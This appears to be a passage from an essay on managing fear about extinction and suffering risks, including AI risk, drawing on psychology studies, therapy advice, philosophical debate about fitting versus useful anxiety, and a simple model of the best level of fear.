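Trials suggest the average benefit of cutting down on news is small. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept their accounts, enough to lift someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Those who deactivated also knew less about the news. The experiment tested giving up a social network rather than frightening articles, and most participants weren't compulsive checkers, who might gain more. Cutting down on news carries little risk, but it is unlikely to cure severe anxiety.

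### Alarm as a choice or a habit

Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, and people often ask him how he copes. In an essay on staying sane, he describes falling apart as partly a role people play because they think characters in a disaster would, and says he decided not to play it. This may help someone who believes that falling apart is the only serious response to bad news, but it is poor advice for someone in the middle of a panic attack, who can't decide to stop and may feel guilty for failing. Yudkowsky doubts that others can learn his methods.

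The LessWrong essay "Here's the Exit" describes alarm about AI as something like an addiction. In its account, a person is already tense, and her mind keeps finding frightening thoughts that seem to explain the tension but also renew it. The essay advises her to stop thinking about AI for a while, pay attention to her body and wait until she is calm.

The essay offers no evidence that this is common, and a person could be tense because she has just read something alarming and true. But she can check whether it applies to her. If her dread moves straight to another subject whenever the news about AI is good, the habit is probably causing more of it than the news is. If her dread rises and falls with her estimate of the risk, the essay's explanation is less likely. Calming down first does no harm, because these dangers rarely require a decision within the hour.

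A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder described such a cycle to Asharq Al-Awsat. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She said her mind tricks her into believing that she'll be safe if she keeps thinking. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control.

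### Compassion instead of shared pain

Distress at others' suffering wears people down, as fear for oneself does. Someone who spends her days reading about factory farms, or about the suffering that digital minds might one day undergo, may begin to feel something like the victims' pain. Psychologists call this empathic distress, and it is unpleasant enough that people often turn away from those who are suffering to feel better themselves. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, recommends cultivating compassion instead, which is a feeling of warmth towards those who suffer and a wish to help them.

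In a small experiment published in 2014, Olga Klimecki and colleagues first trained people to share the feelings of others, and then trained the same people in compassion. After the first training, participants felt worse when they watched videos of people in distress. After the second, their negative feelings returned to about their starting level, and they had more positive feelings. The videos were just as sad, so the participants seem to have learned another way to respond to suffering.

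James Kirby and colleagues (2017) combined 21 randomised trials of compassion training, with 1,285 participants. Compared with control groups, the training reduced anxiety by 0.49 standard deviations and depression by 0.64. Most of the trials were small, with an average of about 60 people, and small trials often exaggerate benefits. The trials also didn't test whether the training makes people who care about suffering risks less distressed or leads them to do more about those risks.

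The exercises usually begin with someone the person loves and extend the same good wishes to strangers. This can help with suffering risks because a person can wish future beings well, and work on their behalf, without picturing what might happen to them. Tomasik has remarked that he can't think about helping others when he feels unwell, which suggests that future beings would be no worse off if people didn't picture their suffering.

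### When to get professional help

Jenny Matthews thinks concern about AI is reasonable but becomes a problem when it consumes a person's day. Poor sleep that lasts for weeks, constant tension or a loss of interest in work and friends are good reasons to see a doctor or therapist. Rodriguez's summary advises people to act on such signs early instead of waiting for a crisis. People in Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name it among the things that helped most, though people who had found these useless may have been less likely to answer.

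Someone who can't stop thinking about a catastrophe, or who repeatedly checks the news and asks for reassurance, may have an anxiety disorder as well as a reasonable worry. The *Slow Guide* recommends exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient might read a short article about AI and then, with a therapist's help, resist searching for reassurance. Greenberg's friend is exposed to his fear each time he flies, but he never stops checking. This treatment is safer with a trained therapist, because someone who pictures the worst alone may only become more frightened.

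A therapist can help a patient without sharing her views about AI. If the patient has already weighed the evidence carefully, she can say so at the first appointment and ask for help with sleep, checking or guilt rather than with her estimate of the risk. There are also programmes for people in this field. Rethink Wellbeing reports that wellbeing improved strongly over 12 weeks among the more than 150 people who have taken its course in cognitive behavioural therapy. But people tend to join such courses when they feel bad, and many would have improved without the course.

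Some people who dwell on suffering risks start to have thoughts of suicide. Anyone who has such thoughts should get help the same day, from a crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services, and tell someone they trust. Nothing known about these risks justifies suicide. Nobody knows how likely they are, and severe anxiety can make a frightening conclusion feel certain when it isn't. Treatment often eases both the anxiety and the suicidal thoughts, even when the person's opinion about the future stays the same.

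## If the fitting fear and the useful fear differ, which should guide us?

A therapist who helps a patient worry less without disputing her estimate of the risk may be reducing a fear that fits the danger. Fritz thinks fitting anxiety and useful anxiety conflict almost constantly, because so many bad things might happen that nobody could feel fitting anxiety about all of them and still live well.

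### Why feeling all the fitting anxiety would be imprudent

Anxiety is unpleasant, and on nearly every theory of wellbeing, unpleasant feelings make a life worse. So Fritz thinks a person always has some prudential reason not to feel anxious. Anyone who thinks it would be prudent to feel as much anxiety as is fitting has to identify a benefit that outweighs the unpleasantness.

The obvious benefit of anxiety is that it can prompt useful action. Someone who worries that she left the stove on goes back and checks. Worrying about a stock market crash she can't prevent may lead her to diversify her savings. In High-Stakes Surgery, however, the surgeons have finished and nobody can learn the result for five minutes, so anxiety achieves nothing. Fritz thinks such cases greatly outnumber the useful ones. A remote chance of benefit doesn't make anxiety prudent. A viewer who worries about a hostage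 negotiation on television might conceivably think of the words that would end it, but a stranger on the subway might also give her a lot of money because she looks sad, and that doesn't make it prudent to be sad on the subway.

Fritz thinks we can sometimes be better off cutting a fitting emotion short, even if fitting emotions are good for us simply because they respond to the world as it is, as true beliefs do. In a case he calls Sad Book, a reader has just finished a book about a series of historical atrocities. She could distract herself and end her sadness sooner than is fitting, without forgetting what she learned or causing herself trouble later. Fritz grants that she may lose something by doing this, but he thinks she would be better off overall, because her beliefs would stay accurate and she could respond just as fittingly to something more pleasant.

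If unease is part of caring, as Kurth holds, anxiety might also benefit a person by making her more virtuous. Fritz changes the surgery case so that someone injects you with a drug that removes all anxiety while you wait, yet you don't care any less about the person you love. Kurth replies to objections like this that someone who never felt any anxiety might be unable to care fully about others. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a good person must worry about everything that merits worry, since she has limited attention to divide among many things.

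Fritz makes a strong case against feeling *all* the anxiety that is fitting, but he doesn't say how much anxiety about extinction would be prudent. Someone could stop worrying about her savings and her stove and keep all her anxiety about engineered pandemics.

### Could useless anxiety be unfitting?

Fitting fear and useful fear would not conflict if anxiety fitted only the dangers that a person should consider when deciding what to do. Most people can do little about extinction, so on this view calm might be fitting for them as well as pleasant.

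Fritz rejects this proposal. A bribe for feeling anxious has no bearing on whether a danger merits anxiety, and whether anxiety would improve someone's decisions seems equally irrelevant. Anyone who disagrees has to explain, without appealing to the benefits of feeling anxious, why being unable to act on a danger should make it merit less anxiety. The proposal also gets some cases wrong. The man behind the unbreakable barrier can't help the child with the dangerous toy, and the relative can't change the result of the surgery, yet anxiety plainly fits both situations.

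### Demons and the wrong kind of reason

Philosophers say that a bribe to feel something is a "reason of the wrong kind" for feeling it. Gertken and Kiesewetter's *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* discusses a standard example in which an evil demon threatens to torture you unless you admire it. The threat gives you a strong incentive to admire the demon but doesn't make the demon admirable. A woman's generosity is the right kind of reason to admire her, because it helps to make her admirable. In Nye's version, from *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the demon will harm your loved ones unless you want to have an odd number of hairs on your head.

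An asteroid's size and course are reasons of the right kind to fear it. The effects of fearing it, such as supporting a programme to deflect asteroids or losing sleep, are reasons of the wrong kind for or against fear. They can be important, but they don't show whether the fear is fitting.

Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of having an attitude are reasons to have it. If a demon threatens to torture us unless we admire it, some think the threat is a reason to admire the demon. As Cosker Rowland describes in *Reasons or fittingness first* (2017), sceptics reply that the threat gives us reasons only to want to admire the demon and to get ourselves to do so.

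One of the sceptics' main arguments is that something is a reason for a response only if a person can respond that way for that reason. You can't admire the demon simply because it will torture you if you don't, but you could visit a hypnotist for that reason. Likewise, a frightened woman can't stop being afraid simply because calm would help her work, but she can put her phone away for that reason. Critics say that sceptics still have to explain why the threat is a reason to want an attitude rather than to have it. Gertken and Kiesewetter answer that if either side has to give an explanation of this kind, both do.

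This dispute makes little difference to what a frightened person should do, since both sides can agree that better sleep is a reason to try to calm down. But on the sceptics' view, her reasons to be afraid and to calm down don't really conflict, just as a film can merit fear even when she has an excellent reason to leave the cinema.

### Can benefits outweigh fit?

If fit and benefit both count as reasons for or against the same feeling, we need some way to weigh them. The philosopher Barry Maguire argued in 2018 that this may be impossible, because reasons for action have weights and whatever makes a feeling fitting does not. Faraci rejects his argument in *We Have No Reason to Think There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes*. *We have reason to think there are reasons for affective attitudes* (2024) also defends the ordinary view that we can have reasons to fear, for example, that our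 friends won't like a film we love.

Fritz mentions a simpler answer, suggested by Maguire and Jack Woods, that standards like fit don't have the authority over us that practical standards have. On that view, wellbeing should guide us whenever it conflicts with fit. Fritz doesn't say how to weigh the two.

That answer may go too far. Suppose a pill would make someone gleeful about human extinction and slightly better at preventing it. Many people would hesitate to take it, and not only because they might look strange. Fritz also grants that someone who very often distracted herself from unpleasant feelings might miss something important in life. So the fact that fear fits the danger may give us a reason to keep some of our unease. But a closer match between fear and danger does not seem worth years of distress.

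### A model of the best level of fear

A simple model with purely illustrative numbers can show how the benefits and costs of fear combine. A person's fear, *f*, ranges from 0 for calm to 10 for terror. The extra help she gives because of her fear is *k*(6*f* − *f*²), where *k* depends on how much difference she can make. The expression in brackets is 5 when *f* is 1 and peaks at 9 when *f* is 3. It falls to 0 at 6 and to −40 at 10, so terror makes her less helpful than calm would.

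The net benefit of her fear is this help multiplied by the stakes, *S*, minus the harm the fear does her, *f*, which gives *Sk*(6*f* − *f*²) − *f*. As fear increases, the help multiplied by the stakes grows at a rate of *Sk*(6 − 2*f*), and the harm grows at a rate of 1. The best level of fear is where these rates are equal, which is *f* = 3 − 1/(2*Sk*).

| *Sk* | Best level of fear | Net benefit at the best level | Net benefit at terror (10) |
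|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −20 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 2.9995 | about 8,997 | −40,010 |

From the second row to the third, the stakes grow a thousandfold and her ability to help stays the same, yet the best level rises only from 2.5 to almost 3. Larger stakes make her own discomfort matter less by comparison, so she should accept more of it to reach the most useful level of fear, but they don't change that level. They also make terror much worse, because more depends on her doing the work well.

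Greenberg makes the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview. He imagines a courageous warrior who goes into battle knowing that his family and whole civilisation might be wiped out. If the warrior goes in terrified, he makes that outcome more likely.

The stakes also matter only in combination with what a person can do. If *S* is a billion and *k* is one in a billion, *Sk* is 1. If a person can do nothing, *k* is zero, fear only harms her, and the best level of fear is zero. The best level is also zero whenever *Sk* is one-sixth or less. Some fear may therefore be useful to an executive who can delay an AI release but not to a man who has already done all he can, even if they agree about the danger.

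In the model, fear stays at a steady level, its harm rises evenly, and it affects only her and not, for example, her children. The model also leaves out whether her fear is fitting and what she would have done for other reasons. If hope or interest in the work would move her just as well, fear may add nothing. No experiment has shown that the most useful level is 3.

The most important assumption is that more fear eventually stops helping. If help were *kf* at every level of fear, the net benefit would be (*Sk* − 1)*f*, and terror would be best whenever *Sk* was above 1. Suppose instead that help kept rising beyond a fear of 3, but by only 0.01*k* for each extra point. When *Sk* is 1,000, each extra point would add 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm, so terror, at 10, would again be best. If help stopped rising at 3, any fear beyond that would only do harm.

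So the case against terror depends on how people work when they are frightened. In experiments on fear appeals, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. This fits the assumption that extra fear stops helping beyond some point, but the experiments tested leaflets and films, not years of work on existential risk.

### Could morality demand that much distress?

Suppose one engineer is an exception, and living in terror would make her slightly better at finding dangerous behaviour in AI systems. If we count everyone's wellbeing equally, even a tiny reduction in the risk to 8 billion people seems to outweigh her misery.

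Her case is an extreme example of a question Rodriguez raised in the interview, about how much of their lives people may keep for themselves. One approach is to organise life around doing good and to justify every exception. Another is to accept that people value several things, such as their friends and their own happiness, and that none automatically comes first. Greenberg takes the second approach. He tries to balance the things he values for their own sake, and has noticed that whatever he neglects starts to matter more to him.

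This may be sensible advice for someone who is exhausted, but it doesn't show that morality permits the balance she finds, because a selfish man could consult his values and keep everything for himself. Greenberg says he is describing what people value rather than what is objectively good, and that the answer may differ for people who believe in an objective morality.

A better argument for a limit starts from ordinary judgments about sacrifice. Most of us would admire a woman for giving a kidney to a stranger, but we wouldn't think she wronged him by keeping it, even though he would gain more than she would lose. Her right to her own body limits what others can demand of it. The same is plausibly true of her peace of mind, especially if she would have to give it up for decades. There will also always be another danger she could help reduce slightly, so without a limit the demands on her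 would never end.

The limit probably isn't absolute. If one hour of terror would certainly save humanity, refusing would be hard to defend. But the engineer would suffer for years, and her work would improve only slightly, if at all. We can reasonably think that morality doesn't require this of her. She may still have a duty to help in ways that are easier for her, such as doing her job carefully or giving money.

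### If only suffering matters

Some moral views seem to leave no room for such a limit. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes a family of views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering. Someone who holds one of these views and worries about suffering risks may feel she has no right to be happy.

In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) considers the strictest version of that ethics, on which only suffering matters in itself and everything else matters only for its effects on suffering. He argues that wellbeing is still very important, because people need it to help. Someone who burns out may take years to recover. People also tend to be most productive later in life, so someone who burns out young can lose more work than she gained by pushing herself too hard.

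He recommends keeping enough wellbeing to stay well away from burnout, rather than as much as possible. Beyond a certain point, more comfort won't make a person more helpful, and she can take on something difficult. But he says there is nothing people must achieve regardless of their health, money or circumstances. Her own fear is also a form of suffering, so even on the strictest view that is a reason for her to be less afraid.

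In *Suffering-focused ethics and the importance of happiness*, Vinding (2021) goes further and calls a reasonably satisfied mind a prerequisite for sustained, productive work on reducing suffering. He adds that advocates who are doing well may attract others to the cause. "Prerequisite" seems too strong, since most people in Greenberg's survey had experienced burnout and many were still working. These arguments also justify protecting a person's wellbeing only while it makes her more helpful. If misery made the engineer better at preventing suffering, she would have to be miserable on the strictest view, though someone who thinks there is a moral limit on sacrifice could say she doesn't have to be.

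### The dial

In the interview, Greenberg asked Rodriguez to imagine how often an ideal version of herself would be "freaked out" about a serious risk. Intense fear still seemed like the correct response to her, but she suspected she held on to this idea because she believed fear and guilt would make her work as hard as she wanted to.

Greenberg then offered her an imaginary dial for setting how much fear she felt. The dial comes from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought their therapists wanted to bring a feeling down to zero, and zero seemed wrong to them. So he asked them what the right level would be.

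Rodriguez's answer, well below her current level of fear but above zero, doesn't show that her first reaction was wrong. Suppose another dial controlled how likely she thought extinction was. She might be happier with it set to 1%, but that wouldn't be evidence that the chance is 1%. Similarly, her answer about the fear dial shows how much fear she would choose to have, which may be less than the danger merits. She learned that she doesn't value matching her fear to the danger enough to live with that much fear.

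The dial can also help someone work out why she wants to keep any fear. She can imagine that her work would be just as good with the dial at zero. If she would then turn it to zero, she wanted fear only because it was useful. If she would still leave it at 1 or 2, she may think that feeling nothing would be unfitting or would mean she had stopped caring. Those beliefs are worth examining separately, since people can care deeply and still be calm.

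Emotions vary through the day. Greenberg points out that a few days after someone you love has died, you may eat breakfast without thinking about the death, then feel overwhelmed by sadness that afternoon. He thinks this is useful, because nobody could function if the sadness never let up. A person who wants to keep some fear of extinction could therefore accept an occasional bad hour instead of trying to stay slightly afraid all the time.

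### How much of this can we choose?

Greenberg says there is no switch for changing what motivates us, and suggests trying out other motives on small, low-stakes tasks. Someone who usually works out of guilt might do one minor project with a friend, or choose one because it interests her, and see whether the work is any worse. He describes himself as a lifelong worrier who has improved a great deal but doesn't expect ever to have a different kind of brain.

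People have much more control over what they read, what they dwell on and when they stop working than over how afraid they feel. So a person who tries sensible ways of calming down and stays frightened hasn't done anything wrong. If she blames herself for being more afraid than is useful, she will only feel guilty as well as afraid.

People can also lower their fear dishonestly. The reader in Sad Book ends her sadness without changing her mind about the atrocities, but someone frightened of extinction may find it easier to decide that the danger isn't real. Or she may calm down honestly but then lose interest in the subject and keep quoting an estimate that is years out of date.

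She can guard against both by writing down her estimate, and her reasons for it, before she tries to feel better. Suppose she writes 10% in March, and by June she is sleeping well and would say 3%. If she has read a good argument or seen new evidence, the lower figure may be right. If only her mood has changed, she should recheck her reasons, because fear may have distorted her judgment in March, or relief may be distorting it now. If the reasons still seem sound, her estimate should stay at 10%, however calm she feels.
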